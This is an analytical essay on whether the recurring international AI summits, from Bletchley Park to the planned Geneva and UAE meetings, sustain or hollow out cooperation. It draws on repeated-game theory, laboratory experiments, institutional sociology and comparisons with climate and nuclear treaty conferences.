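# Do Regular Meetings Sustain or Hollow Out International AI Safety Cooperation?

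## The international meetings on AI safety and how often they are held

Since November 2023, governments have met at a series of international summits on advanced artificial intelligence. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, dealt with the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The next will be in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host one in 2028. No treaty requires these meetings. A government volunteers to host each one and usually sets the agenda and the guest list.

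People disagree about whether regular meetings do any good. Supporters expect officials and companies to get things done in time for a scheduled meeting, while sceptics expect the meetings to fill up with speeches and declarations that change very little. People have long had the same argument about the yearly UN climate conferences and the five-yearly reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

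### The AI summit series

The first summits were planned close together. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a UK government press release from the opening day at Bletchley Park, said that the Republic of Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley Park. Both summits were held later than planned. The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, nearly three weeks after the six months were up, and had grown into a two-day summit with Britain as co-host (UK government, *AI Seoul Summit 2024*). The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, fifteen months after Bletchley Park (French Foreign Ministry, *AI Action Summit*, 2025).

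The whole New Delhi event ran from 16 to 20 February 2026, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), but the heading of the declaration gives 18 and 19 February, as shown in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Which dates are used changes the intervals before and after the summit by two days. The Geneva summit is due on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

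| Summit | Host | Dates | Days since previous opening | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | – | – |
| Seoul | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom | 21–22 May 2024 | 202 | 6.6 |
| Paris | France, with India | 10–11 February 2025 | 265 | 8.7 |
| New Delhi | India | 16–20 February 2026 | 371 | 12.2 |
| Geneva | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates | 21–22 June 2027 | 490 | 16.1 |
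| United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | 2028 | – | – |

The gap between meetings has grown each time, from under 7 months to about 9, then 12, then 16. The United Arab Emirates has announced only the year of its meeting, so the meeting could fall anywhere from 6 to 18 months after Geneva.

Much of that trend depends on Seoul, though. The organisers first planned it as a small online event, and national leaders met by video. Without Seoul, the gaps between the full in-person summits are about 15, 12 and 16 months. That looks more like a roughly annual event that tends to run late than a series that is steadily slowing down.

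A forum's cadence depends on how predictable its dates are as well as how often it meets, and the summit series has arguably become more predictable. Delegates knew the hosts for only about the next year when they left Bletchley Park, but through 2028 when they left New Delhi. Exact dates still arrive late. In February 2026, the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) promised a summit only for "the first half of 2027". La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that a Swiss minister announced the exact dates on 6 July 2026, which gave 350 days' notice.

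There is also an informal habit of the next host co-chairing the current summit. India co-chaired Paris before hosting New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair Geneva before hosting in 2028. Some older bodies have a formal version of this, called a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together so that work carries over when the chair changes.

### Other AI forums on the calendar

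The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states, has hardly established a regular schedule yet. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second follows in New York in May 2027, about ten months later and only weeks before the Geneva summit. As Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the Dialogue has a mandate for only that one further session, whereas the 40-member scientific panel that informs it has a three-year remit.

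AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test and study advanced AI systems, have their own ten-member network, which includes the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, 2024). The next meeting was in Vancouver and was due to start on 14 July 2025 (Yoo, *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*, 2025). In San Diego in early December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). They planned to meet again at the New Delhi summit, and gathered in Seoul later in 2026 alongside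 a machine learning conference. The second meeting came just under eight months after the first, and the third came less than five months after the second, so the technical network was meeting more often while the summits were becoming less frequent.

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI and its risks. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley Park, and a first version came out with the Seoul summit under the leadership of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. Later editions appeared shortly before Paris and New Delhi. (Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, so the two efforts share a leader as well as a subject.)

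### Three older cases for comparison

There have been only four AI summits, while older forums have had much longer to succeed or stagnate. The states in the UN climate convention have met nearly every year since 1995 at the Conference of the Parties (COP). Its presidency rotates among the UN's five regional groups and usually goes to the host country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) normally has a review conference every five years, with preparatory sessions in between. Member states choose a new president for each review conference.

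The remaining case is bodies whose presidency passes from one member to the next on a schedule. In the Council of the European Union, each presidency lasts six months. In the G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies, it lasts a year, and the G20 also has a troika. The G7 leaders' meeting at Évian in June 2026 was the 52nd.

These forums, which run at intervals from six months to five years, also differ from the AI summits in how they are scheduled. Climate and nuclear treaties provide for meetings, and a member of the Council of the European Union knows years ahead when it will hold the presidency. An AI summit takes place because a government wants to hold one.

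### Telling momentum from ritual

A meeting's output is the declarations, commitments, reports and new bodies it produces. Follow-through is whether participants later act on it. A meeting is a ritual, as the term is used here, if it recurs and issues texts without changing what participants do. It has momentum if it leads participants to do something they would not otherwise have done, and the next meeting builds on that. Neither is directly visible, but one can check five things.

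New commitments are the obvious place to start, but they are also the easiest to miscount. A commitment is new if it goes beyond earlier texts, and it is worth counting if someone could later check whether it was met. The number of documents is a poor guide to the number of such commitments. At Évian, the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, but none mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme under which AI developers report how they manage risks, even though its reporting framework had been updated only the month before.

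Follow-through takes longer to observe and matters more. In Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed safety pledges, including one to publish their plans for severe risks before the Paris summit. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society tracker that, after the deadline, listed six firms as having met the pledges in full, four in part, and six as having fallen short. The success rate is 38% if only full compliance counts and 63% if partial compliance is included. Any figure for follow-through depends on this kind of choice and on who does the grading.

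Attendance has a level (presidents, ministers or officials) and a breadth (how many countries, and which). A meeting can have broad attendance without high-level representation from a major country. La Télé reported that the UN Dialogue drew several thousand participants from more than 170 countries, but the United States, home to much of the leading AI industry, took part at working level, with a White House adviser delivering its remarks. Attendance is also the weakest of the five measures, because leaders will readily attend ceremonial events. High turnout is consistent with meetings either sustaining cooperation or hollowing it out, while a steady drop in the rank of attendees is more informative.

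Much work takes place between the main meetings, and this is called intersessional work. The French Foreign Ministry counted more than 800 participants in contact groups before the Paris meeting. The UN Dialogue received over 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations, and Switzerland plans a "Road to Geneva" series of preparatory events. But all of this prepares for the next meeting, and even meetings held only as a ritual need preparation. Work that carries out an existing agreement, or that would continue without a summit to prepare for, is better evidence of momentum. One example is the institutes' joint testing of AI systems, which had reached its third round by the Vancouver meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

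Then there are the items that pass unresolved from one meeting to the next. The institutes' network offers an unusually clean example. After San Diego its British member, the AI Security Institute, published a list of points on which the members agreed and five questions on which they did not, in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. By the time of the Seoul gathering, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes, member institutes had published papers on three of the five:

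- Singapore's on how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it
- Canada's on which information evaluators should share
- France's on what to put first when money and time are short

The other two questions, about the use of risk models and how flexible report templates should be, had no such paper. The network had also finished the guidance document that Britain had promised for that year. A paper does not settle a question, of course, but the list did move. In a ritual one would expect to find the same unresolved paragraph in text after text. (An old item is not damning by itself. Negotiators sometimes keep a hard question on the agenda because dropping it would be worse.)

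These measures will sometimes give conflicting results, and combining them into a single score would hide those cases. A forum that makes new pledges every year but never revisits the old ones does well on the first measure, even though it is a ritual. Another forum may have nothing new to announce while it carries out what it decided three years ago.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

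Governments call meetings about problems that already worry them, and worried governments act with or without a meeting. So even if governments do more about AI in years when a summit takes place, that doesn't show that the summits caused it.

Suppose that governments would adopt 10 new safety measures in a year of alarm without a meeting and 12 with one, and that they would adopt 4 in a quiet year without a meeting. If the forum meets only in the year of alarm, an observer who compares the two years will credit the meeting with 8 measures, when it added 2 and the alarm accounts for the other 6. The effect of a meeting in a given year is $Y_1 - Y_0$, where $Y_1$ is what governments do that year if the forum meets and $Y_0$ is what they do if it does not. Only one of the two ever happens. Comparing years with and without meetings can also understate the effect. If governments call extra meetings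 when cooperation is breaking down, meetings will coincide with failure, and useful ones will look harmful.

A fixed calendar removes part of this problem, because an annual conference is not held in response to that year's worries. But it also leaves no years without a meeting for comparison. The intervals between the AI summits do vary, but each is longer than the one before, so their length has risen in step with everything else that changed after 2023, including the summits' agendas, the politics of the major powers and the abilities of the AI systems. Four intervals, one of them still running, are not enough to separate these influences.

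The timing of announcements can also mislead. A minister with a policy ready in December may hold it back for a summit in February, so announcements can cluster around summits even if the total over the year stays the same. Summits also take place close to other meetings. Tanner and colleagues report that in roughly six weeks of summer 2026, the G7 leaders met in France, the UN Dialogue and two other UN gatherings took place in Geneva, and China hosted a world AI conference in Shanghai. If a government changed its AI policy that August, the organisers of any of these meetings could claim credit.

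The nearest thing to an experiment is a disruption unrelated to how the talks were going. The Covid-19 pandemic led organisers to move the 2020 climate conference to 2021 and the 2020 NPT review to 2022, but it also changed much else in those years, so even this comparison is rough. Dated documents can also help. The Seoul pledges named the Paris summit as their deadline, so there is a specific date and list of firms to check. A burst of publications just before that date would be good evidence that the summit affected when companies published. It is harder to establish whether they would have published at all without it.

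## The case that regular meetings sustain cooperation

The practical case for regular summits is that deadlines get people to finish things. The fullest version for AI comes from Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They write that the early summits' regular cadence "proved essential for translating initial discussions into firm commitments". Their main example is the Seoul safety pledges, which had the Paris summit as their deadline. They call the summits a "forcing function", meaning something that makes people act when they would otherwise delay, and say the meetings gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence.

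In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues asked for "an established cadence" and a more consistent timetable in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They thought that gaps of six to nine months might suit the speed of AI development. Because heads of government are hard to gather that often, they wanted hosts chosen two summits ahead. They also wanted companies to report at the summits on their earlier promises, and suggested that locking in old commitments might matter more than strengthening them. In *The AI Summit Series*, another GovAI piece, Velasco argues that momentum also depends on keeping the subject consistent, because hosts can build on each other's work only if they are working on the same thing.

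Some of these people have inside knowledge of the summits. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's lead authors, ran the British government's work on AI, including Bletchley Park, and was its co-lead negotiator for Seoul. He is well placed to know why companies signed, but he also has a reason to think well of the result. The two groups are also not independent, since four of the five people who wrote the January piece put their names to the Oxford memo.

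The bigger problem is that only two summits had taken place when the memo came out, with one interval between them. One interval can't show that a regular rhythm works better than an irregular one. Velasco and colleagues describe the memo as a practical briefing rather than academic research. They also credit the summits' distinctive subject and the personal efforts of national leaders, so even on their account cadence was one of several causes. Firmer support for the claim has to come from the general theory of cooperation and from evidence outside AI.

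### Why meeting again can make cooperation pay

The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane set out the classic theory of cooperation between states in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). "Anarchy" here means only that no world government enforces promises. They explain much of the cooperation and conflict between states by three factors: how far the states' interests overlap, how many states are involved, and the "shadow of the future", which is how much later dealings weigh on today's choice. Regular meetings mainly affect the shadow of the future.

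The prisoner's dilemma is the standard way to show this. Suppose two governments have agreed to make their companies test new AI systems before release. Each can keep the agreement or quietly break it. Each gets 3 points if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that government gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a government scores higher by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both break it and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

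Repetition can change this. Suppose both governments follow a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the value today of a point in the next round. Cooperating for ever is worth $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = 3/(1-\delta)$. Cheating now brings 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, which is worth $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if

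$3/(1-\delta) \ge 5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$, which simplifies to $\delta \ge (5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$.

Now suppose that a government can answer a breach only at the next meeting, so a round lasts as long as the gap between meetings. Suppose also that governments discount the future at a rate of 0.3 a year. If meetings are $t$ years apart, then $\delta = e^{-0.3t}$. (A longer round multiplies all four payoffs by the same amount, so the threshold stays at 0.5.)

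| Gap between meetings | Discount factor | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 202 days (Bletchley Park to Seoul) | 0.85 | Yes |
| 1 year (climate conferences) | 0.74 | Yes |
| 490 days (New Delhi to Geneva) | 0.67 | Yes |
| 2.3 years | 0.50 | Only just |
| 5 years (NPT review conferences) | 0.22 | No |

The 2.3 years comes from comparing what a cheat gains and loses. A cheat gains 2 points a year until the next meeting and loses 2 points every year after that. Cheating therefore brings a net gain if more than half of the future, after discounting, lies before the next meeting.

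These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured what governments would gain by breaking an AI agreement. The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At a rate of 0.1, the longest workable gap between meetings is 6.9 years, so reviews every five years would be frequent enough. At a rate of 1, it is about 8 months, which is shorter than every gap in the AI summit series except the first. A government might discount that steeply if it thought the next year or two would decide who leads in AI.

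Passing the threshold also makes cooperation possible, but not certain. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will keep cheating however often they meet. The model has only two players, while Bletchley Park had 28 participants and France invited about 90 countries to Paris. Grim trigger is a poor rule for a group that size because one government's cheating would end cooperation for everybody.

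### Do governments have to wait for a meeting?

A government can respond to a breach the day after discovering it, by stopping exports, withholding test results or dropping its own restraint. The assumption that governments can respond only at a meeting is therefore the shakiest. If discovery and response take three months through ordinary channels, the discount factor is about 0.93 whether the forum meets every year, every five years or never, so the meetings don't affect whether a government gains by cheating.

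This is probably why the "No" in the table's last row is too pessimistic. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit civilian nuclear sites year-round, and other states can respond to their findings without waiting for the next NPT review conference.

Companies can also cooperate without meetings if they can observe and respond to each other quickly. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) gives the example of American airlines, which in the early 1990s began using a computer system that let them watch their rivals' fares and change their own quickly. According to the US Department of Justice, this made it easier for them to keep prices high together, costing passengers up to $2 billion.

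Meetings could still shorten the wait in some cases. Governments and companies may disclose certain things only because a meeting is coming up, and there are some responses that no government wants to make alone. But neither applies to every AI commitment. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety plan the day after the deadline, whether or not there is a summit. And a summit is unlikely to reveal that a developer has secretly skipped its safety tests.

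### What happens in the laboratory

Friedman and Oprea also ran the cleanest available test of frequency. They paired students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, anonymously for 60-second games of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Players earned 10 points each if both cooperated, and a player who cooperated while the other defected got nothing. The points for defecting against a cooperator and for mutual defection varied. Some pairs could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw each other's choices at once. Other pairs played eight rounds of 7.5 seconds, and the rest made a single choice for the whole minute.

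Once the students were used to the game, mutual cooperation averaged nearly 80% among pairs who could respond at any moment, about 30% among pairs who played eight rounds, and zero among pairs who chose only once. The researchers then varied the number of rounds from 2 to 60. Cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the rounds got shorter, and with one-second rounds it was close to the level in continuous play. The length of the game and the money at stake stayed the same, so the difference came from how often players could respond.

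Discounting can't explain this, because the games lasted only a minute. The students also knew when each game would end, and in standard theory they should then defect throughout. A player has nothing to lose by defecting in the last round, so there is no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Friedman and Oprea favour the explanation that when rounds are more frequent, a player loses less by giving the other side a chance to cooperate. Suppose a player plans to defect only in the last round, but retaliates if the other side defects first. With the harshest payoffs in the experiment, that player gives up at most $16/n$ points per round on average, compared with the best possible timing, where $n$ is the number of rounds. With 8 rounds that is 2 points, a fifth of the reward for cooperating. With 60 rounds it is 0.27.

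That is encouraging for supporters of frequent contact, but the experiment varied how quickly players could see and answer each other's actions, not how often they met to talk. It included nothing like a summit, and each student had only one partner, whose choices they saw perfectly.

People are also much less calculating than the theory assumes. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had students play a repeated dilemma against a computer and told them it followed grim trigger, so they had no doubt about what their opponent would do. Only 1–3% of the students made every choice as the theory predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. Governments have more time and advisers than students, but it would still be a mistake to treat 2.3 years, or any such figure, as the point where cooperation suddenly collapses.

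### When more frequent checking makes things worse

Governments rarely see each other's behaviour as clearly as the students did, and this leads to a serious objection to frequent review. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, study partners who get only unreliable evidence about each other's actions. They separate three changes:

- the partners become more patient (a lower interest rate)
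- each action stays fixed for a shorter time
- the evidence that has built up comes out after a shorter delay

With perfect monitoring, all three changes have the same effect. With unreliable evidence, more patience always helps cooperation, but when the partners are already patient, the other two changes always make it harder.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a monitor checks a government every month and reports either "clean" or "alarm". An honest government sets off a false alarm in 10% of months, and a cheating government sets off an alarm in 30%. Let $g$ be what a government gains by cheating for one month.

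Under monthly review, other governments punish a government after every alarm. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least $g/0.2 = 5g$ to deter it. An honest government receives this penalty by mistake in one month out of ten, so it loses $0.5g$ a month on average, or $6g$ a year.

Under yearly review, nobody sees the results until December, and other governments punish only if there were three or more alarms. One month of cheating changes the outcome only if the other eleven months produced exactly two alarms (about a 21% chance). Cheating therefore adds only about 4 percentage points to the chance of punishment, so the penalty has to be much larger to deter it, about $23.5g$. But an honest government has only an 11% chance of reaching three alarms in a year, so it loses less overall to false punishments.

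| | Monthly review | Yearly review |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that trigger a penalty | 1 | 3 or more |
| Smallest penalty that deters a month of cheating | $5g$ | about $23.5g$ |
| Chance of punishing an honest government | 10% a month | 11% a year |
| Average yearly cost to an honest government | $6g$ | about $2.6g$ |

The yearly system deters long-term cheating as well. A government that cheats all year gains $12g$ but faces about $15g$ in extra expected penalties.

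Publishing the results every month but judging them only in December would let governments see their own running score. A government with no alarms by the end of October could cheat for the last two months without any risk, since it could reach two alarms at most. A government with three alarms by April would have nothing more to lose until the new year. If the results stay sealed, neither government knows how many alarms it has, so cheating is risky in every month.

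In January, a penalty due in December deters less than an immediate one, so the result depends on patience. The rate of 0.3 a year in the earlier example may be too high for the result to apply, in which case the argument for frequent meetings survives. The objection also concerns only how often reviews take place, not how predictable they are, since a review on the same day every year is still regular.

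For AI, then, the right interval probably depends on what governments want to check. They can get good evidence of whether a company has published a document, so frequent checks do little harm. Evidence about whether its safety practices are good is much noisier. Some companies fell between success and failure even on the fairly simple Seoul pledges. The regular public scrutiny that Dennis and colleagues want would suit promises to publish documents better than promises to have good safety practices.

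### Regular meetings and armed disputes

Meetings may also help by letting governments learn what other governments want, which the models above leave out. The political scientist Yoram Haftel studied this in regional economic organisations. Earlier researchers who asked whether such organisations keep the peace had treated them as all alike. In *Designing for Peace*, Haftel (2007) compares their features and argues that two make it easier for governments to settle quarrels peacefully: cooperation on a wide range of economic issues, and regular meetings of high-level officials. He argues that both do this by giving governments information about each other's interests and resolve. He measures conflict using militarised interstate disputes, a standard measure in political science that includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting.

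In *Regional Economic Institutions and Conflict Mitigation*, Haftel (2012) uses data on 25 organisations from the 1980s and 1990s, plus a case study of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He finds fewer armed conflicts among members that interact regularly.

This evidence is closer to international summits than any laboratory game, since the meetings involved real governments with a lot at stake. But the sample of 25 organisations is small, and those whose officials meet regularly may also have wide economic agendas, so it is hard to tell which feature matters. Good relations could also be the cause of regular meetings, since neighbours on good terms find it easy to keep meeting, while governments close to conflict cancel. The findings are also of little help in choosing the best interval between meetings, because they compare more regular contact with less regular contact.

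Trade blocs also differ greatly from AI summits. Members of a regional organisation have trade to lose if relations break down, but participants in an AI summit have no such benefits at stake. Avoiding a border clash is a different task from persuading a government to accept limits on a technology it hopes to lead. The role of information may still apply to AI, because officials may misread a rival they never meet, even if their government can retaliate at any time.

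### Keeping a forum ready for a crisis

Another argument for regular meetings is that, even if they achieve little now, they will already be in place if a crisis makes governments want to act. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), a news analysis from the week before the New Delhi summit, predicted few concrete results. An unnamed expert on international governance told Transformer that the most important thing was for the series to continue. If something bad happened in "2029 or whatever" and everybody agreed on the need to act, he said, "we'll be very grateful to have a summit series at that point".

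This argument treats a forum as insurance. The forum is worth maintaining if $pB > c$, where $c$ is its yearly cost, $p$ is the yearly probability of a crisis, and $B$ is the value of having the forum ready in that crisis. If $p$ is 5%, $B$ has to be more than 20 times the yearly cost. That isn't a demanding condition if the alternative is to build a new institution during an emergency. Dennis and colleagues think the summit series may already have saved years compared with the usual way of building institutions. They also point out that it included both the United States and China from the start, so nobody would have to negotiate over whether to invite them.

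The G20 offers some support for the value of regular meetings. Its finance ministers and central bank governors had been meeting since 1999, mostly without much public attention. In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the countries' leaders met as a group for the first time and used the forum to coordinate their response to the financial crisis. The membership list and the contacts already existed. But the leaders' summit was new, which suggests that governments can improvise a lot when they are frightened enough, and that a low-profile forum of officials may be all the preparation they need.

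The reporter responded that gratitude for a forum's mere existence is "a depressingly low bar", though perhaps the only one available at the moment. Another problem is that empty summits cannot count as evidence against the insurance argument until a crisis arrives. The insurance also works only if the people who would have to act in a crisis keep attending. Velasco notes that senior figures already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several other AI meetings to choose from, and will not prioritize a summit that offers them nothing distinctive. A series that keeps meeting for the sake of a future emergency could therefore lose the participants it would need when one came. Velasco and colleagues, who support a regular schedule, similarly warn that without enough preparation time and administrative support, frequent summits could become "repetitive, substanceless" events.

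## The case that regular meetings turn into ritual

Sceptics think empty summits are what normally happens when governments meet on a schedule, while supporters see them as a risk that good preparation can avoid. A standing meeting gives governments an easy way to show concern. Leaders attend, officials agree on a text, and the next host books a venue, but nobody has to change a policy. After a few rounds, people start to count merely holding the meeting as a success.

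The mild version of this argument is that regular meetings add nothing, so $Y_1 - Y_0$, the effect defined earlier, is zero. In the harsh version the effect is negative, because a summit lets governments respond to public concern with a declaration when they would otherwise have had to act. Meetings hollow out cooperation only if the harsh version is true, and most of the academic work supports the mild one at best.

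### Ceremonies cut off from the work

The oldest explanation comes from sociology. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt many departments, rules and programmes because society regards them as proper, even when they seem to have little to do with daily work. A company with a safety department looks responsible to courts and insurers, whether or not the department makes anyone safer. This legitimacy brings the company money and improves its chance of survival.

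These formal structures often conflict with the practical work, and close inspection would expose the conflict. So organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals and avoid inspecting it closely. They make goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and count activities instead: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this, and everybody assumes that everybody else is acting in good faith.

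Decoupling is most likely where results are hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car and reject it, but it is much harder to show that a school failed to educate someone. AI safety declarations are more like schooling, because nobody can measure how far a declaration lowered the risk of a catastrophe, though anyone can count the countries that endorsed it. If the theory applies to AI summits, hosts will publicise attendance and endorsements, write goals so vague that no signatory could fail to meet them, and avoid asking signatories what they did about last year's promises.

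Meyer and Rowan built the theory from examples, mainly schools, hospitals and businesses, and suggested ways to test it but didn't run the tests. Their most stable cases also have guaranteed support, since governments fund schools almost automatically. An AI summit needs a new volunteer host each time, so some government has to expect a benefit from hosting it, though prestige may be enough.

Steig, Lövbrand and colleagues (2026), in *The Show Must Go On?*, similarly describe the UN climate conferences as scripted theatre. When pledges fall short, governments promise better ones later, so each failure becomes a reason to meet again. The researchers also see the script starting to fail, since only 64 of 196 states had submitted updated pledges by an extended deadline in September 2025. They interpret what people say and do at the conferences, which can reveal how participants justify the process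 but can't show what emissions would have been without the conferences.

### Negotiators who stop learning

Haftel argued that governments learn what other governments want by meeting regularly. Depledge (2006), who had worked in the UN climate secretariat, argues in *The Opposite of Learning* that this learning can stop. She calls the condition ossification, and she thought it was happening in the climate talks. Negotiators in an ossifying regime can't process new information, new ideas don't circulate, and people who meet year after year don't come to understand or trust each other any better.

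It is easy to see how repetition could contribute. A delegate who reads out last year's position runs no risk at home, while one who explores a compromise may have to explain it to an angry minister. But the frequency of meetings is not among the causes that Depledge lists:

- an entrenched divide between rich and developing countries
- the complexity of the process
- poor conditions for communication
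- demanding rules for making decisions
- obstruction by some participants
- the absence of the United States
- weak implementation

Most of these problems would affect a forum that met every five years just as much. Depledge also found that people were still learning about climate change in some places, especially outside the negotiations, and she thought progress on domestic policies would revive the talks. On that account, stale meetings partly result from governments' failure to act, and may also cause it.

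Ossification does not describe the AI summits well, because each host has changed the subject, and delegates can hardly repeat a fixed position on a question that is no longer on the agenda. But they may still fail to learn, because what they worked out at one summit is of little use at the next.

Some critics of the climate talks are harsher. *We need to stop pretending the COP process works* (2025), a commentary from OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and finance, argues that the conferences have made small steps seem normal when they were meant to speed governments up.

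### Counting the zombies

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) tried to find out how often international bodies carry on without achieving anything. She studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. All had a secretariat and aimed at free trade among their members, which gave her a result to measure.

She first estimated how much each pair of countries should trade, using what economists call a gravity model. Large economies trade more with each other, and distant ones trade less:

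$\ln(\text{predicted trade}) = a + b_1 \ln(\text{GDP}_1) + b_2 \ln(\text{GDP}_2) - b_3 \ln(\text{distance}) + \dots$

The remaining terms cover a shared border, a common language and colonial ties. Gray then subtracted predicted trade from actual trade, added up the differences for each organisation's members, and checked a yearbook of international organisations for signs of activity. She coded each organisation again every year.

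| Trade among members | Organisation active that year | Organisation inactive or missing from the yearbook |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the prediction | Alive | Dead |
| Below the prediction | Zombie | Dead |

About 52% were classed as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as zombies. An organisation can change category from year to year, so these appear to be shares of all the yearly observations rather than of the 70 organisations. That helps to explain why the share of dead bodies looks small beside the figure in *Death of international organizations*, which covers intergovernmental bodies of every kind created since 1815. More than a third of those no longer exist.

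The 38% is less damning than it sounds, because a gravity model runs through the middle of the data, so many groups of countries will fall below it whatever their organisations do. Among the active organisations, zombies make up 38 out of 90, or 42%. If membership made no difference to trade, we might expect about half, though this is only a rough guide because countries don't join organisations at random. But Gray's codes agreed closely with other researchers' ratings of the same kinds of organisation, so she was probably measuring something real.

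The study also doesn't show that regular meetings turn living bodies into zombies. If they did, older organisations should be zombies more often, but Gray found no clear effect of age. She found that it did matter whether an organisation's staff had real independence and whether its headquarters was in a city where good people wanted to work. One of her examples supports the case for regular meetings. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency. Gray codes it as a zombie from that year, and as alive again in 2013, after its members had resumed full meetings.

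She also says that bodies without a secretariat need different criteria. The AI summit series has no secretariat, so her percentages don't measure its risk of becoming a zombie. The study does show that a forum can survive for years without doing what its members set it up to do, so survival is poor evidence of success.

Gray's later paper, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), describes a more familiar kind of ritual in the Caribbean Community, whose members produce a steady stream of meetings, plans and communiqués. Its leaders have complained for years that governments don't carry out what they declare. Part of the reason is that governments often send delegates who have no authority to commit them to anything.

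### What a fixed date rewards

A deadline pressures the host to announce something, and an announcement is easier to produce than a result. The host gets credit for a new pledge on the day it is announced, but if companies or governments keep it three years later, another country will be chairing the meetings.

In *COP experts* (2025), the climate news site Carbon Brief asked 16 people how to reform the climate conferences, and some described this problem. Thomas Hale, a public policy professor at Oxford, says that changing presidencies have put the voluntary initiatives around the conferences through a "boom-bust" cycle in which "new announcements trump delivery". Jennifer Allan of Cardiff University says that presidencies have few incentives to follow up on the commitments they broker. She has also studied the side events and finds that they have shifted from implementation towards showing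 off what is new. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, but the two researchers based them on different parts of the conferences.

A fixed date also favours broad texts. Suppose each participant independently has a 5% chance of refusing to accept a particular sentence. The sentence then survives with probability $0.95^n$, where $n$ is the number of participants. That is 24% for the 28 participants at Bletchley Park, and about 1% for the 91 countries and international organisations that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The true odds are better than this because real governments follow each other's lead. Given unlimited time, the host could negotiate over a disputed sentence, but when the meeting is days away the host will delete it. Vagueness can also lose signatories, however. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it lacked practical clarity.

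Hosts can also fill the gap with old material. A company can present a data centre it was going to build anyway, and a minister can rename an existing programme. Proving this requires tracing an announcement to an earlier plan or budget. The critics of the AI summits discussed here have not done that, so repackaging remains a reasonable suspicion.

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 100 participants at Bletchley Park, over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. The last figure is so high mostly because New Delhi was the first of the summits that people could attend without an invitation, and it doesn't measure what governments agreed. Large meetings also take up time. Hale complains that the yearly climate conference pushes the whole climate community's work into a rush at the end of the year, which is one of the few concrete ways a regular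 meeting could leave cooperation worse off.

### The charge against the AI summits

Critics say the AI summits have become showcases. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, argues that France and India both ran their summits as trade events, mainly to attract private investment in their own AI industries. At the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. CPPR, an Indian think tank, puts the New Delhi total at $250 billion in its commentary *India AI Summit* and notes that none of it was binding. The commitments that 13 AI companies endorsed in New Delhi were also non-binding.

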